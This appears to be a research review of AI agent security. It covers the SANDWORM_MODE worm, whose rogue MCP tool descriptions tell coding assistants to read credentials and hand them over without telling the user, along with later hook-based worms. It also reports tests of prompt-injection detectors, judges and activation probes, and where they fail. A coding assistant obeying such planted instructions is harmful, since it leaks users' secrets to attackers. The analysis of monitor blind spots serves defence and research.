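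The shortest delay is 48 hours, far longer than an automatic sandbox usually runs. Raj (2026), in *SANDWORM_MODE*, an analysis for the security company Endor Labs, puts a typical sandbox run at 30 to 120 seconds. Raj writes that a sandbox would therefore record only the first stage's "relatively benign-looking" theft of credentials.

That seems to understate what a sandbox could find. One of the packages imitated a tool that checks whether a screen can display coloured text, and such a tool has no reason to read publishing tokens. A sandbox with fake tokens in the usual places could have caught the theft in the first minute. The delay does hide everything the worm does later, which an investigator needs to know to work out what a victim has lost.

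CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) points out that the delay also means a company may have deleted its record of the installation by the time the second stage runs. If a company kept detailed records for 72 hours, and every delay between 48 and 96 hours were equally likely, half of its infected computers would start the second stage after the record of the installation was gone. Keeping records for a few days longer would prevent this.

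Many CI systems create a fresh machine for each build and delete it soon afterwards, so a program that waited two days would never reach its second stage. CI systems also often hold the credentials for publishing software, which the worm needs in order to spread. The first stage therefore looks for settings that identify five common CI systems and skips the delay if it finds one.

This exception should let analysts trigger the second stage immediately by making a sandbox present itself as a CI system. Anyone with a copy of the worm can also read both stages without running it, because the worm, unlike Gauss, carries its own decryption key.

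### A tool server with hidden instructions

The second stage writes a small MCP server into a hidden folder and adds it to the settings of any of five coding assistants it finds: Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf. When one of these assistants next starts, it treats the rogue server as another source of tools.

The server offers three tools that seem harmless. Each tool's description, which developers rarely read, ends with instructions for the assistant to read the user's login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets before it uses the tool. The assistant is also instructed to pass these secrets to the server in the tool call without telling the user.

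The worm's own code could already read the same files, so using the assistant gave the attacker little extra access. It did help disguise the file reads, since coding assistants open files all day. It also helped the attacker stay on the machine, because the rogue server remains in the assistant's settings after a developer deletes the npm package.

In this version, the assistant's part of the theft was apparently unfinished. Raj found that the server saved the credentials to a file on the same computer, but found no code to send the file to the attacker. A later version might have added such code, or another program might have collected the file. CrowdStrike says the instructions told assistants to steal the secrets, which accurately describes the instructions' purpose but overstates what the samples could do.

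It is also unclear whether any assistant followed the instructions. Raj calls the campaign "active exploitation", but the evidence is the code in the published packages. Neither Raj nor CrowdStrike describes a case in which a developer's assistant read the files, or reports a test of how often assistants follow the instructions.

### Functions that were switched off

The worm contains a routine that erases the user's home folder if it loses access to both GitHub and npm. Raj found this routine switched off in every sample, consistent with Socket's examination, so it was probably off in the packages that developers could download, although CrowdStrike describes it as though it were active. If it had been on, a company that responded to an infection by blocking both services might have triggered the deletion.

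A second inactive function would have rewritten the worm's code to make each copy look different to a scanner. It would have used a language model on the victim's computer to rename variables, rearrange the code and add useless lines. A network monitor would not have recorded the requests to the model, because they would never have left the machine. The function would presumably have worked only on the computers of developers who already ran such a model.

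Socket took these switches as a sign that the attackers were still developing the worm. Its functions for stealing credentials, spreading and changing assistants' settings were all active.

### What one infected computer would have recorded

The table shows events on a developer's laptop from installation to the assistant's first misdirected file read. It assumes the assistant obeys, and lists the second-stage events in the order Raj gives.

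| Time | Event | Where a monitor could record it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The developer installs the misspelt package | Package manager's history; network |
| First use, within seconds | The package reads tokens and wallet files and sends cryptocurrency keys to the attacker | Endpoint sensor; network |
| Next 48 to 96 hours | The worm waits | Nothing new to record |
| End of the delay | The second stage appears on disk for a few milliseconds and starts | Endpoint sensor, if it records such short-lived files |
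| Soon afterwards | The worm changes the developer's projects, publishes infected packages and sends out stolen data | GitHub and npm account histories; network |
| Next | It creates the rogue server and adds it to the assistants' settings | Endpoint sensor |
| Next | It changes the settings of Git, which tracks versions of code, so that new projects are infected too | Endpoint sensor |
| When the assistant next starts | The hidden instructions enter the prompt | Model input |
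| During a later task | The assistant reads secret files and passes their contents to the server | Tool gateway; endpoint sensor |

The first theft comes at least two days before the assistant does anything wrong, so a monitor that watched only the assistant would be too late to prevent it. The last part of the attack is better stopped when the assistant's settings are changed, before the model has read the instructions. A company could let assistants load only approved MCP servers, and wouldn't have to judge whether a description was malicious. But if 500 developers each added one legitimate server a month, someone would have to approve about 24 servers every working day.

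After Socket's disclosure, CrowdStrike tried to write endpoint detections for 14 of the worm's behaviours. Nine produced some signal, but only two were reliable enough to show customers as alerts. The successful detections flagged Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, when it used files or commands that it rarely has a legitimate reason to use. CrowdStrike kept the other seven as silent signals for its own analysts. It abandoned the remaining five because ordinary developer tools produce the same records.

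CrowdStrike doesn't publish false-positive rates for these detections, and it demonstrates one of them on an imitation of the worm. The figures therefore show how much of the worm's behaviour CrowdStrike's sensor could distinguish from normal work, not how many infections it caught.

### How scanners found the packages

Scanners of new packages could detect the worm before its second stage ran. Raj reports that Endor Labs' scanner flagged the packages two to five minutes after publication. They contained a large block of scrambled code that decrypted and ran itself as soon as a program loaded the package. The same author had also published several imitations of other packages within a short time. In one imitation, a few lines that loaded a hidden file replaced the original's entire main file.

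CrowdStrike writes that scrambling like this gets past many scanners because the malicious instructions appear only when the package runs. That can be true of scanners that look for known malicious code. But the scrambling also made the packages conspicuous, since a small tool for coloured text doesn't normally need 160 kilobytes of encrypted code. Asghar and colleagues' tests on ordinary software showed that encryption alone is a poor warning sign. It is much stronger evidence when the package also has a misspelt name and an author who has just published several others.

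Endor Labs sells the scanner, and Raj doesn't report how many harmless packages it flags. The result still suggests that the worm's environment checks didn't protect it from a scanner that reads a package instead of running it. npm has since removed all the known packages.

### Later worms in 2026

Socket saw similarities between SANDWORM_MODE and Shai-Hulud, a worm that hit roughly 800 npm packages in September and November 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *New 'Sandworm_Mode' Supply Chain Attack Hits NPM*. Socket couldn't tell whether SANDWORM_MODE was a descendant of Shai-Hulud or a copy by someone else. Several more worms of this kind appeared during 2026, and most used coding assistants in simpler ways than SANDWORM_MODE did.

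In May, Mini Shai-Hulud added hooks to Claude Code and the code editor VS Code. A hook is a command that a program runs automatically at a certain moment. *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the hooks ran the credential stealer again whenever the developer opened either program. Hooks run without involving the model, so the attack works even if the model resists injected instructions. A monitor that inspects only the model's input would miss it, but an endpoint sensor could still record the changed settings and the new process.

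Some of these packages also had valid certificates, because the attackers had taken over the real build process. The certificates correctly identified the system that built each package, but they couldn't show that its contents were safe.

On 3 June, an attacker added the Miasma worm and its hooks directly to five shared projects on GitHub, according to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos*. The worm could start through Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code or the command that runs a project's tests, so developers didn't have to install a package. Opening a copied project could be enough to start it, according to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*.

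One of Miasma's files did contain text for a coding assistant. Dataminr, a company that sells threat alerts, identifies it as custom rules that Cursor loads with a project. Dataminr also describes published source code, said to be Miasma's, with hooks for 13 coding agents. The code could target 15 tools in total, including those it reaches through other settings files.

By July, a version of Miasma in packages for AsyncAPI, a standard for describing how programs exchange messages, had its own conditions for running. @IT's *npmサプライチェーン攻撃は新段階に ClaudeやCursorを狙う自己増殖マルウェアの正体* (2026) reports that it stopped if it found a virtual machine, certain endpoint security products or Russian language settings. The virtual machine check may keep it from running on some build servers, since many of those are virtual machines. Criminal malware often avoids Russian computers, probably so its authors don't attract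 the attention of Russian police.

Because the worm checks for security products, a company with one of them might escape infection even if the product couldn't detect the worm. The product vendor's records would then contain few infections and make Miasma look rarer than it was.

ChainDrop, in August, spread through much more popular software. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported over 400 infected packages, and *The worm you catch by opening a file* (Heaton, 2026) later gave the number as 444. The worm's code was in the archive that developers download but not in the public source code (Antipov, 2026, *Червь Shai-Hulud добрался до npm*), so a reviewer had to examine the archive itself. Opening a project in VS Code could start the worm. Heaton presents this as new, but Miasma had already used the same method in June.

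Scanning at publication remained useful but unreliable. In September, someone uploaded four packages containing an unchanged Shai-Hulud payload from May. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* reports that they passed npm's new scan, which holds each package for 5 to 15 minutes. The scan should have caught the payload easily, because researchers had published its hash months earlier.

Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports a much faster detection in October, when researchers identified a malicious release of a package for Tensorlake, a platform for running AI agents, about 11 minutes after publication. The package averages 12,000 downloads a week, so it would normally be downloaded about 13 times in 11 minutes. More downloads may have followed before npm removed the release.

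This worm stole the configuration files of several AI tools. It also monitored the GitHub tokens it had stolen, and if the victim revoked one, it would in some circumstances try to erase the user's home folder. Revoking stolen tokens is normally one of a defender's first steps, but in this case it would be safer to switch off the infected computer first.

### Which parts were promptware

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) propose the name "promptware" for prompts that make an AI application behave like malware. They argue that the term "prompt injection" draws too much attention to how an attack begins. Security teams already divide conventional attacks into stages, known as a kill chain, and try to have a defence at each one. The paper describes a seven-stage kill chain for promptware. One of its co-authors, Bruce Schneier, also co-wrote the 1998 paper on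 environmental keying.

The paper applies the stages to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Nine reached five stages, and none went further. In the paper's table, the average rose from 2.7 stages in 2023 to 3.75 in 2024 and 3.95 from 2025 onwards. The paper describes this increase as steady, but most of it came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 average is based on only three cases.

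The counts also depend on broad definitions. EchoLeak has four stages in the paper. One is persistence, because the attacker's email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it, but the demonstrated theft only required Copilot to answer one question. Reprompt is one of only two cases in which the attacker could keep sending the model new instructions.

SANDWORM_MODE as a whole isn't promptware, because the paper's definition requires the attack to start with a prompt, and this one started with a software package. But we can use the same seven stages to identify which parts of the worm relied on the model.

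| Stage | Meaning for promptware | SANDWORM_MODE | Code or text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile instructions enter the model's context | The worm installs a server whose tool descriptions enter the prompt | Both |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something it would normally refuse | The descriptions present reading secrets as necessary preparation | Text |
| Reconnaissance | The model explores what it can reach | The worm checks for CI systems and looks for assistants' settings | Code |
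| Persistence | The instructions survive beyond one response | The settings load the server again in each session | Code, which keeps the text in place |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions over time | The worm can download its code again, but the assistant's instructions stay fixed | Code, in a limited form |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or systems | The worm infects other packages and projects | Code |
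| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | The worm steals credentials, and the assistant may collect more | Both |

The worm could steal credentials and spread even if every assistant ignored the hidden text. The text depended on the worm's code to reach the assistant, and probably to send out whatever the assistant collected. A detector of malicious text would therefore have supplemented ordinary malware detection against SANDWORM_MODE, but would have been a poor substitute for it.

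In several cases in the paper, the prompt injection came before the malware. In attacks on Claude's computer-use feature and on the coding agent Devin, injected text made the agent run conventional malware, which gave the attacker lasting access and remote control. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports a later case in which a text file planted on a real computer contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious package. Codex complied in over 90% of the researchers' tests. An investigator who finds hostile text should therefore check which programs the agent has run, just as someone who removes a worm like SANDWORM_MODE should check the assistant's settings.

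Brodt and colleagues also list canary tokens, unique decoy data that raises an alarm when someone uses or transmits it, among their defences. These suit this worm well because it searches for secrets in predictable places and instructs the assistant to do so too. If the decoy is a fake login key, an alarm triggered only by the attacker using it would miss copies that the rogue server saved but never sent. An endpoint sensor could raise an alarm whenever any program other than backup software opens the decoy file.

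## Fifteen text detectors tested on what agents read

A text detector could have done little against SANDWORM_MODE, which relied mostly on ordinary code. EchoLeak and the cloaked web pages depended on text, so a company that recognised the text as hostile in time could have stopped them. To catch such text, developers increasingly place a small classifier between an agent's tools and its model. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of these detectors on the kind of text that tools return to agents. The detector with the best score on one well-known benchmark missed almost every injection in another.

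### How a classifier screens a tool output

Most of the detectors have between 68 million and 600 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the models that run agents. When a tool returns a result, the agent's software passes it to the detector before adding it to the prompt, and the detector outputs a score between 0 and 1 instead of text. In Meta's Prompt Guard 2, the score is the probability that the detector assigns to the label "malicious" rather than "benign", according to Mozilla's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2*. If the score exceeds a threshold, usually 0.5, the agent's software drops the text or stops the task and asks a person.

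In the invoice example, the detector would receive the supplier's email and the attached invoice as two separate texts. It normally doesn't receive the employee's request, so it must judge a sentence about a bank account by its wording alone. If it screened only tool outputs, it also wouldn't receive the tool descriptions where SANDWORM_MODE hid its instructions.

Ten of the fifteen detectors accept at most 512 tokens at once, roughly 400 English words. The software therefore has to split a longer document into segments and use the highest segment score, so a harmless one has several chances to cause a false alarm.

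Checking text with Prompt Guard 2 adds little delay. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the security software that includes this detector and that Meta uses in its own products. On a data-centre graphics card, Prompt Guard 2 takes 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens, and a smaller version takes 19. Checking four short tool outputs would add less than half a second to a task.

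### Why an overall score can mislead

Developers often summarise a detector's performance with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. Chennabasappa and colleagues tested two generations of Prompt Guard on English jailbreaks, prompts meant to talk a model out of its restrictions. Prompt Guard 1 had a slightly higher AUC than Prompt Guard 2 (0.987 versus 0.980), but at a 1% false-positive rate Prompt Guard 1 caught 21.2% of attacks, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5%.

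The AUC covers every possible threshold, including many that would produce far too many false alarms. A few harmless texts with very high scores barely lower it, but an operator who wants few false alarms must then set the threshold above the scores of most attacks.

*PromptShield* (2025) similarly found that the original Prompt Guard, at its standard threshold, caught 22.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless text. The paper considers that too many false alarms for practical use. Liu therefore compares detectors by the share of attacks they catch at a 1% false positive rate.

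### Replaying tasks without a language model

Measuring false alarms requires text that is certainly harmless and resembles what the agent receives. Earlier comparisons did not always use such text. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a Mozilla.ai post from November 2025, praised a detector called PIGuard for finding injections in emails and tables. But the harmless examples were ordinary chatbot prompts, so a detector could have scored well partly by distinguishing emails and tables from prompts.

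PIGuard appears to have flagged about 26% of harmless prompts in the email test, although the post concludes that it lets harmless prompts through. It caught 96% of the 11,250 attacks, and 79% of its alarms were correct, which implies about 2,900 false alarms among 11,248 harmless prompts. The table test gives almost the same false positive rate.

Liu obtained harmless tool outputs from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated office built to test how well agents resist injections. It has 97 tasks involving email, calendars, chat, travel and banking, such as paying a bill or reserving a hotel. Each task comes with a list of tool calls that solve it. Liu ran these calls directly, without a language model choosing what to do, and recorded 339 outputs. None contained an attacker's text, so any alarm a detector raised on them was false.

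The same method produced 1,533 harmless outputs from the 675 retail and airline tasks in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that simulates customer service. *τ-bench* is a useful second test because it uses different tools from AgentDojo and formats their results differently.

Replaying the correct calls makes the test easy to run and repeat, but it leaves out the error messages and irrelevant search results that a real agent encounters when it makes mistakes. A detector might flag those at a different rate than the results of correct calls.

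Liu then placed attacks where an outsider could write to the simulated environments, and replayed the same calls. An output counted as injected if it differed from its clean version; otherwise it counted as harmless. This resembles running malware in two sandboxes, but is much more reliable because the simulated tools should return the same result unless their data has changed.

Liu's first attempt used a simpler method, searching each output for the attack's exact words. It labelled every output containing one common type of attack as harmless, because AgentDojo rearranges long lines when it formats a tool's result and the words no longer matched. Correct alarms on those outputs would have been counted as false ones.

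For AgentDojo, the main comparison used 432 injected outputs with three of the benchmark's own attack types. τ-bench has no attacks, so Liu created 584 injected outputs by adding instructions from a separate collection, InjecAgent, to product names. A seller on an online marketplace could plausibly write such names.

The third set of tests came from BIPIA, a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023). According to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), BIPIA covers summarization and questions about emails, web pages, tables and code. Liu used the email, table and code tasks. The attacks in these tasks are in documents rather than in the structured records that an agent's tools often return.

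### What the detectors caught

The table shows six of the fifteen detectors. Academic researchers developed PIGuard, and Meta developed Prompt Guard 2. The other four are newer models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The figures for false alarms and blocked tasks use each detector's standard threshold. Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of the task's harmless outputs.

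| Detector | AgentDojo: harmless outputs flagged | AgentDojo: tasks blocked | AgentDojo: injections caught at 1% FPR | τ-bench: injections caught at 1% FPR | BIPIA: injections caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
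| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard came first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. At its standard threshold, it caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. Some of these false alarms had very high scores, including a score of 1.00 for a message confirming a password update. Raising the threshold enough to avoid most false alarms therefore made it miss nearly all the attacks.

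Horizon-Labs had the best results on both agent benchmarks. Prismor fell from 72.2% on AgentDojo to 15.2% on τ-bench, while Sheltron rose from 20.1% to 95.2%, so even a test on one simulated agent can poorly predict how a detector will do on another.

Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For detection on BIPIA and AgentDojo, tau was 0.01, so the ranking on one benchmark was almost no help in predicting the ranking on the other. Between AgentDojo and τ-bench it was 0.28, so about 64% of pairs of detectors kept the same order, ignoring ties. With only fifteen detectors, a moderate relationship might not reach statistical significance, but it would still be a weak basis for choosing a detector.

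False alarms were more predictable. About 84% of detector pairs ranked in the same order by FPR on AgentDojo and τ-bench (tau = 0.67). FPR on ordinary text predicted FPR on these benchmarks much less well. A detector from the security company ProtectAI would probably have passed a company's test on old emails, since it flagged only 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages, but it flagged 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's.

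The 1% comparisons are less precise than they look. AgentDojo's main comparison has 585 harmless outputs, so the threshold depends on the five or six highest-scoring ones. Liu also set each threshold on the same outputs used to measure detection, which a company can't do with future traffic. The security company NeuralTrust warns that the 1% target for its *prompt-guard-oss-small* applies to its own validation data and may not hold in production.

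### From flagged outputs to blocked tasks

AgentDojo's 339 outputs came from 97 tasks, or about 3.5 per task, so false alarms can interrupt a larger share of tasks than of outputs. If PIGuard's false alarms were independent and every task had 3.5 outputs, the share of tasks blocked would be

1 − (1 − 0.295)³·⁵ ≈ 0.71, or about 70%.

The measured figure was 59.8%, which suggests that the false alarms cluster, with several in some tasks and none in others. This would happen if PIGuard repeatedly flagged the results of certain tools. Some of the difference could also come from tasks having unequal numbers of outputs, but that can't explain all of it, because two other detectors flagged similar shares of the same outputs and blocked quite different shares of tasks. ProtectAI's detector flagged 30.1% of outputs and blocked 69.1% of tasks, while Prompt Guard 1 flagged 31.9% and blocked 53.6%.

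Clustering reduces the number of blocked tasks, but it can make particular work almost impossible. An employee who updates passwords every day may be unable to use the agent, though colleagues who rarely use the affected tools may never notice the detector. The company therefore needs to know which tasks fail as well as how many.

Some false alarms are easy to prevent without retraining the detector. AgentDojo returns records with field names, such as "message", beside the values. When Liu removed the names, PIGuard's FPR fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught about as many attacks. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of each text, and using the label for tool results instead of the general one reduced its FPR on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. But even without the field names, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks at 1% FPR.

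### Why familiar attacks were still hard to find

PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu could investigate why its results were uneven. The data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, consisting of complete emails, tables and answers about code, some with attacks inserted.

BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. Liu used only the test half for the main results and found none of those attacks in PIGuard's training data. When Liu added the training half, PIGuard's detection rate rose only from 95.1% to 97.9%. Its high score therefore did not depend on having seen the exact attacks, but it had been trained on the same kinds of documents, with the same kind of attacks inserted in the same way.

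On τ-bench, the situation was reversed. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts rather than as part of a tool output. When Liu placed the attacks in product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with an attack it hadn't seen, so having seen an attack apparently didn't help it recognize it in a new setting.

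This is good evidence against a large benefit, but only nine of the 62 attacks were new to PIGuard. If Liu used each attack about equally often, those nine account for roughly 85 outputs, too few to rule out an advantage of about eight percentage points on familiar attacks.

Liu concludes that a detector works when the form of its input resembles the form of its training data. The Horizon-Labs detector's results support this explanation. Its developers trained it on documents and tool results with planted instructions, and it scored highest on both agent benchmarks. Liu searched the five relevant datasets for attacks from the three benchmarks and found none, but the search could find only exact copies, so it might have missed paraphrases.

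Other results are harder to explain by whether a detector was trained on agent data. Prompt Guard 2 caught more than half the attacks in both agent benchmarks with almost no false alarms, though the information published with it doesn't mention training on agent data. Sheltron, which was trained on agent data, caught only a fifth of the attacks in AgentDojo. The wording of the attacks probably matters too. AgentDojo's attacks are explicit commands to the model, much like the jailbreaks Prompt Guard 2 is meant to detect. Prismor's training data also consisted of prompts, which may be why it did well on AgentDojo and badly on τ-bench.

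The detectors also differ in size, design and amount of training data, so the study can't isolate the effect of the form of the training attacks. A better test would train two copies of the same detector on the same attacks, giving one copy the attacks as short prompts and the other the attacks inside tool outputs. Until someone does that, the safest conclusion is that a list of known attacks isn't enough to train a reliable detector.

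*InjecGuard* (2024), the paper behind PIGuard, had already shown a related weakness in some detectors, which had learned to treat words such as "ignore" as signs of an attack even in harmless sentences. PIGuard was designed to reduce such errors. The password message contained no suspicious word, which suggests that the solution for ordinary sentences did not extend to tool outputs.

### Asking a language model to judge

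A company can also use a general-purpose language model as a "judge" of whether a tool output looks like an attack. Unlike most of the classifiers, a judge can take the user's request into account, so it could detect that nobody asked for a payment to a new account.

Liu tested two language models from 2024 as judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Liu gave each model the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. Liu calculated a score from the probabilities of the answers "Yes" and "No".

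At a 1% false positive rate, the Qwen judge caught 57.4% of injections on AgentDojo and 54.3% on τ-bench. The Llama judge caught 55.3% on AgentDojo and 78.3% on τ-bench, but a few unusual harmless outputs made its AgentDojo result very uncertain (95% interval 26.6% to 75.2%). Llama's training data ended six months before AgentDojo's release, so the model could not have memorised the benchmark.

Both judges did worse than Horizon-Labs, which is at least twenty times smaller. This result may not hold for judges in general, because both models are small and about two years old, and Liu tried only one set of instructions. A larger current model might do much better, but a company would have to pay to run it on every tool output. A judge is also a language model that reads the attacker's text, so an injection could affect its answer. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model to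 score AgentDojo for this reason.

Chennabasappa and colleagues describe AlignmentCheck, a judge that examines the agent's reasoning and actions, instead of the incoming text, for signs that the agent has stopped pursuing the user's goal. They ran AlignmentCheck and Prompt Guard 2 on recordings of ten models performing AgentDojo tasks.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
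| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

AlignmentCheck stopped more attacks but prevented the agents from finishing almost a tenth of the tasks they would otherwise have completed. It was also much slower. The figures may overstate its performance, because an attack counted as stopped if an alarm came at any point in the recording, even after the agent had sent the money.

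### Attacks that change only the answer

All of AgentDojo's attacks try to make the agent take an action, such as sending a message or a payment. BIPIA also includes attacks that change how the model answers the user or make it perform an unrelated task. Liu found large gaps in what each method could detect, again at a 1% false positive rate.

Sheltron caught 87% of the attacks that altered the answer, and the Qwen judge caught 1%. But of the code attacks meant to do active harm, Sheltron caught 16% and the judge caught 61%. The judge had instructions to look for unwanted actions or tasks and to ignore ordinary requests between people, so a broader question might have improved its results, probably with more false alarms.

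The unrelated tasks were the hardest to detect. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of these attacks, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other method caught more than 20%. Many would only be a nuisance in an office, since the tasks themselves are harmless.

Attacks that change the agent's answer, such as the web page that promoted a spa, are more worrying because other monitors may also miss them. A company concerned about biased recommendations should include such attacks when testing a text detector.

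### When injections are rare

Even Horizon-Labs' results could produce mostly false alarms in normal use. Assume that one tool output in 10,000 contains an injection. This rate is only an illustration. A detector that catches 82% of injections at 1% FPR would produce the following results for every 10,000 outputs:

- Correct alarms: 1 × 0.82 = 0.82 on average
- False alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- False alarms for each correct one: 100 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 122

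If one output in 100 contained an injection, there would be only about 1.2 false alarms for each correct one. A company may not know which of these rates is closer to its own.

A lower FPR would help but is hard to verify. The detector would need an FPR of about 0.008% to raise one false alarm for each correct one at the assumed rate. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, but its true FPR could still be as high as about 0.9% at 95% confidence. On the larger τ-bench set, it flagged 0.7%. Showing that the rate is below 0.008% with the same confidence would take over 36,000 independent harmless outputs with no false alarms.

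A company can collect that many outputs from its own agents. If attacks are rare, nearly all the outputs will be harmless, so the share that the detector flags is a good estimate of its FPR, and staff need to examine only the flagged ones. Measuring the detection rate is harder because the company also needs realistic attacks.

The benefit of a detector also depends on how often the agent's model follows injections. Claude Opus 5 followed 0.2% of single attacks in Anthropic's version of the Gray Swan test. If it followed real injections at the same rate, and one output in 10,000 contained an injection, one attack would succeed in every five million outputs. A detector with a 1% FPR would raise about 50,000 false alarms over those outputs. With a model that follows most injections, hundreds of attacks would succeed over the same number of outputs if nothing else stopped them, and the detector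 could prevent many of them for the same number of false alarms.

The acceptable FPR also depends on what happens after an alarm. If each false alarm stops a task, an FPR of 1% would interrupt about 3.4% of tasks with 3.5 outputs, which some companies might accept. If every alarm goes to a security analyst, even a modest number of agents could produce more alarms than anyone has time to investigate. A company could also let flagged outputs through but require the user's approval before the agent sends money or data outside the company. Harmless tasks that involve neither would then continue without interruption.

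### How far the results apply

Both agent benchmarks use simulated tools with tidy, invented records. Real agents also receive long documents, web pages and badly formatted data, and Liu's results show that formatting alone can change the FPR severalfold. Putting the τ-bench attacks in product names probably made them easier to detect, because a command looks out of place there. An instruction in a long email, like the one in EchoLeak, could be much harder to distinguish from ordinary business text.

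Liu used published attacks that did not adapt to the detectors. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attackers who adapt to a defence can greatly lower its detection rate. Liu's detection rates are therefore better treated as upper limits than as forecasts, but the false-positive rates don't depend on the attacker.

The study covers only downloadable detectors. Large companies may instead buy commercial services that run on the vendor's computers, and these could perform better or worse. Liu was the only author and used Anthropic's Claude to write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper. Independent researchers should repeat the work, which is feasible because Liu published the code.

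Earlier research supports some of these findings. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a ProtectAI detector on AgentDojo in 2024. With the detector, 8% of attacks succeeded, but it had too many false positives and the agent completed substantially fewer tasks. Chennabasappa and colleagues' recordings also show that Prompt Guard 2 disrupts few tasks. It lowered the share of tasks completed from 47.7% to 47.0%, a relative drop of about 1.5%, while Liu estimated that it would block 2.1% of tasks.

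### The case for using a detector anyway

A good detector can prevent some attacks and takes little effort to add. It doesn't require changes to the agent or access to its model, so a company can use one with a rented model, where activation probes (tests of the model's internal numbers) are normally impossible. It is also simpler to install than provenance rules, which need a record of where every piece of text came from.

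The best detectors in Liu's study (Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and both versions of Prompt Guard 2) flagged less than 1% of harmless outputs on each agent benchmark and caught over half the attacks. In Chennabasappa and colleagues' test, Prompt Guard 2 cut successful attacks by more than half. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful, though limited, because they can block unsophisticated attacks. Much of the hostile text researchers have found on the web so far is unsophisticated.

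Published scores alone are a poor basis for choosing a detector. A company could run several detectors on a few thousand outputs from its own agents, reject those that block too many tasks, and then test the rest with attacks placed where outsiders can write. It should repeat the test after adding a new tool, because the detector may respond differently to the new tool's output format.

The company also needs to limit what the agent can do when the detector misses something, for example with a list of approved payment accounts. Sheltron's documentation recommends enforcing permissions at the point where an agent acts.

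## Testing whether outside text has influenced the agent

The classifiers that Liu tested use only a passage's wording, not what the agent does after reading it. Activation probes and causal tests look for an effect on the agent. Probes examine the model's internal state, and causal tests check whether the agent would propose the same action without the text. Provenance rules limit what each source's data can affect, but don't measure influence.

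### Probes inside the model

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state or the model's activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists and estimates, for instance, the probability that an attacker has hijacked the agent. The probe needs little extra compute because the model already produces these numbers.

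Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, trained probes for nine open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built 576 scenarios in AgentDojo's simulated bank by combining 16 user tasks with nine attacker goals and four styles of injection. With no defence, the injections hijacked the models in 82% to 100% of the scenarios. Six common defences, including a warning in the prompt and a second model acting as a judge, barely changed this rate, and all six slightly raised it on Qwen3-14B.

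The researchers then collected pairs of runs, one in which the agent followed the attacker and one in which it kept to the user's task. They recorded the hidden states where the tool output enters the model and where the model commits to its next tool call. The probe was a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. They trained it on 80% of the runs, using the layer that gave the best predictions, and tested it on the rest.

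They also tried a simpler method based on similarity. It computes the direction in which hidden states shift when an attack succeeds, then measures how closely a new state points in that direction. The table shows the share of hijacked runs that each method caught at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Model | Probe at the function call | Probe at the tool output | Similarity at the tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
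| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.9% | 100% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.0% | 97.1% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.0% | 98.7% | 37.0% |

Moving the check ahead of the function call raised detection on Qwen3-14B from 53% to 97.12%. Checking earlier is also more useful because the agent hasn't yet chosen an action and the software can still withhold the text.

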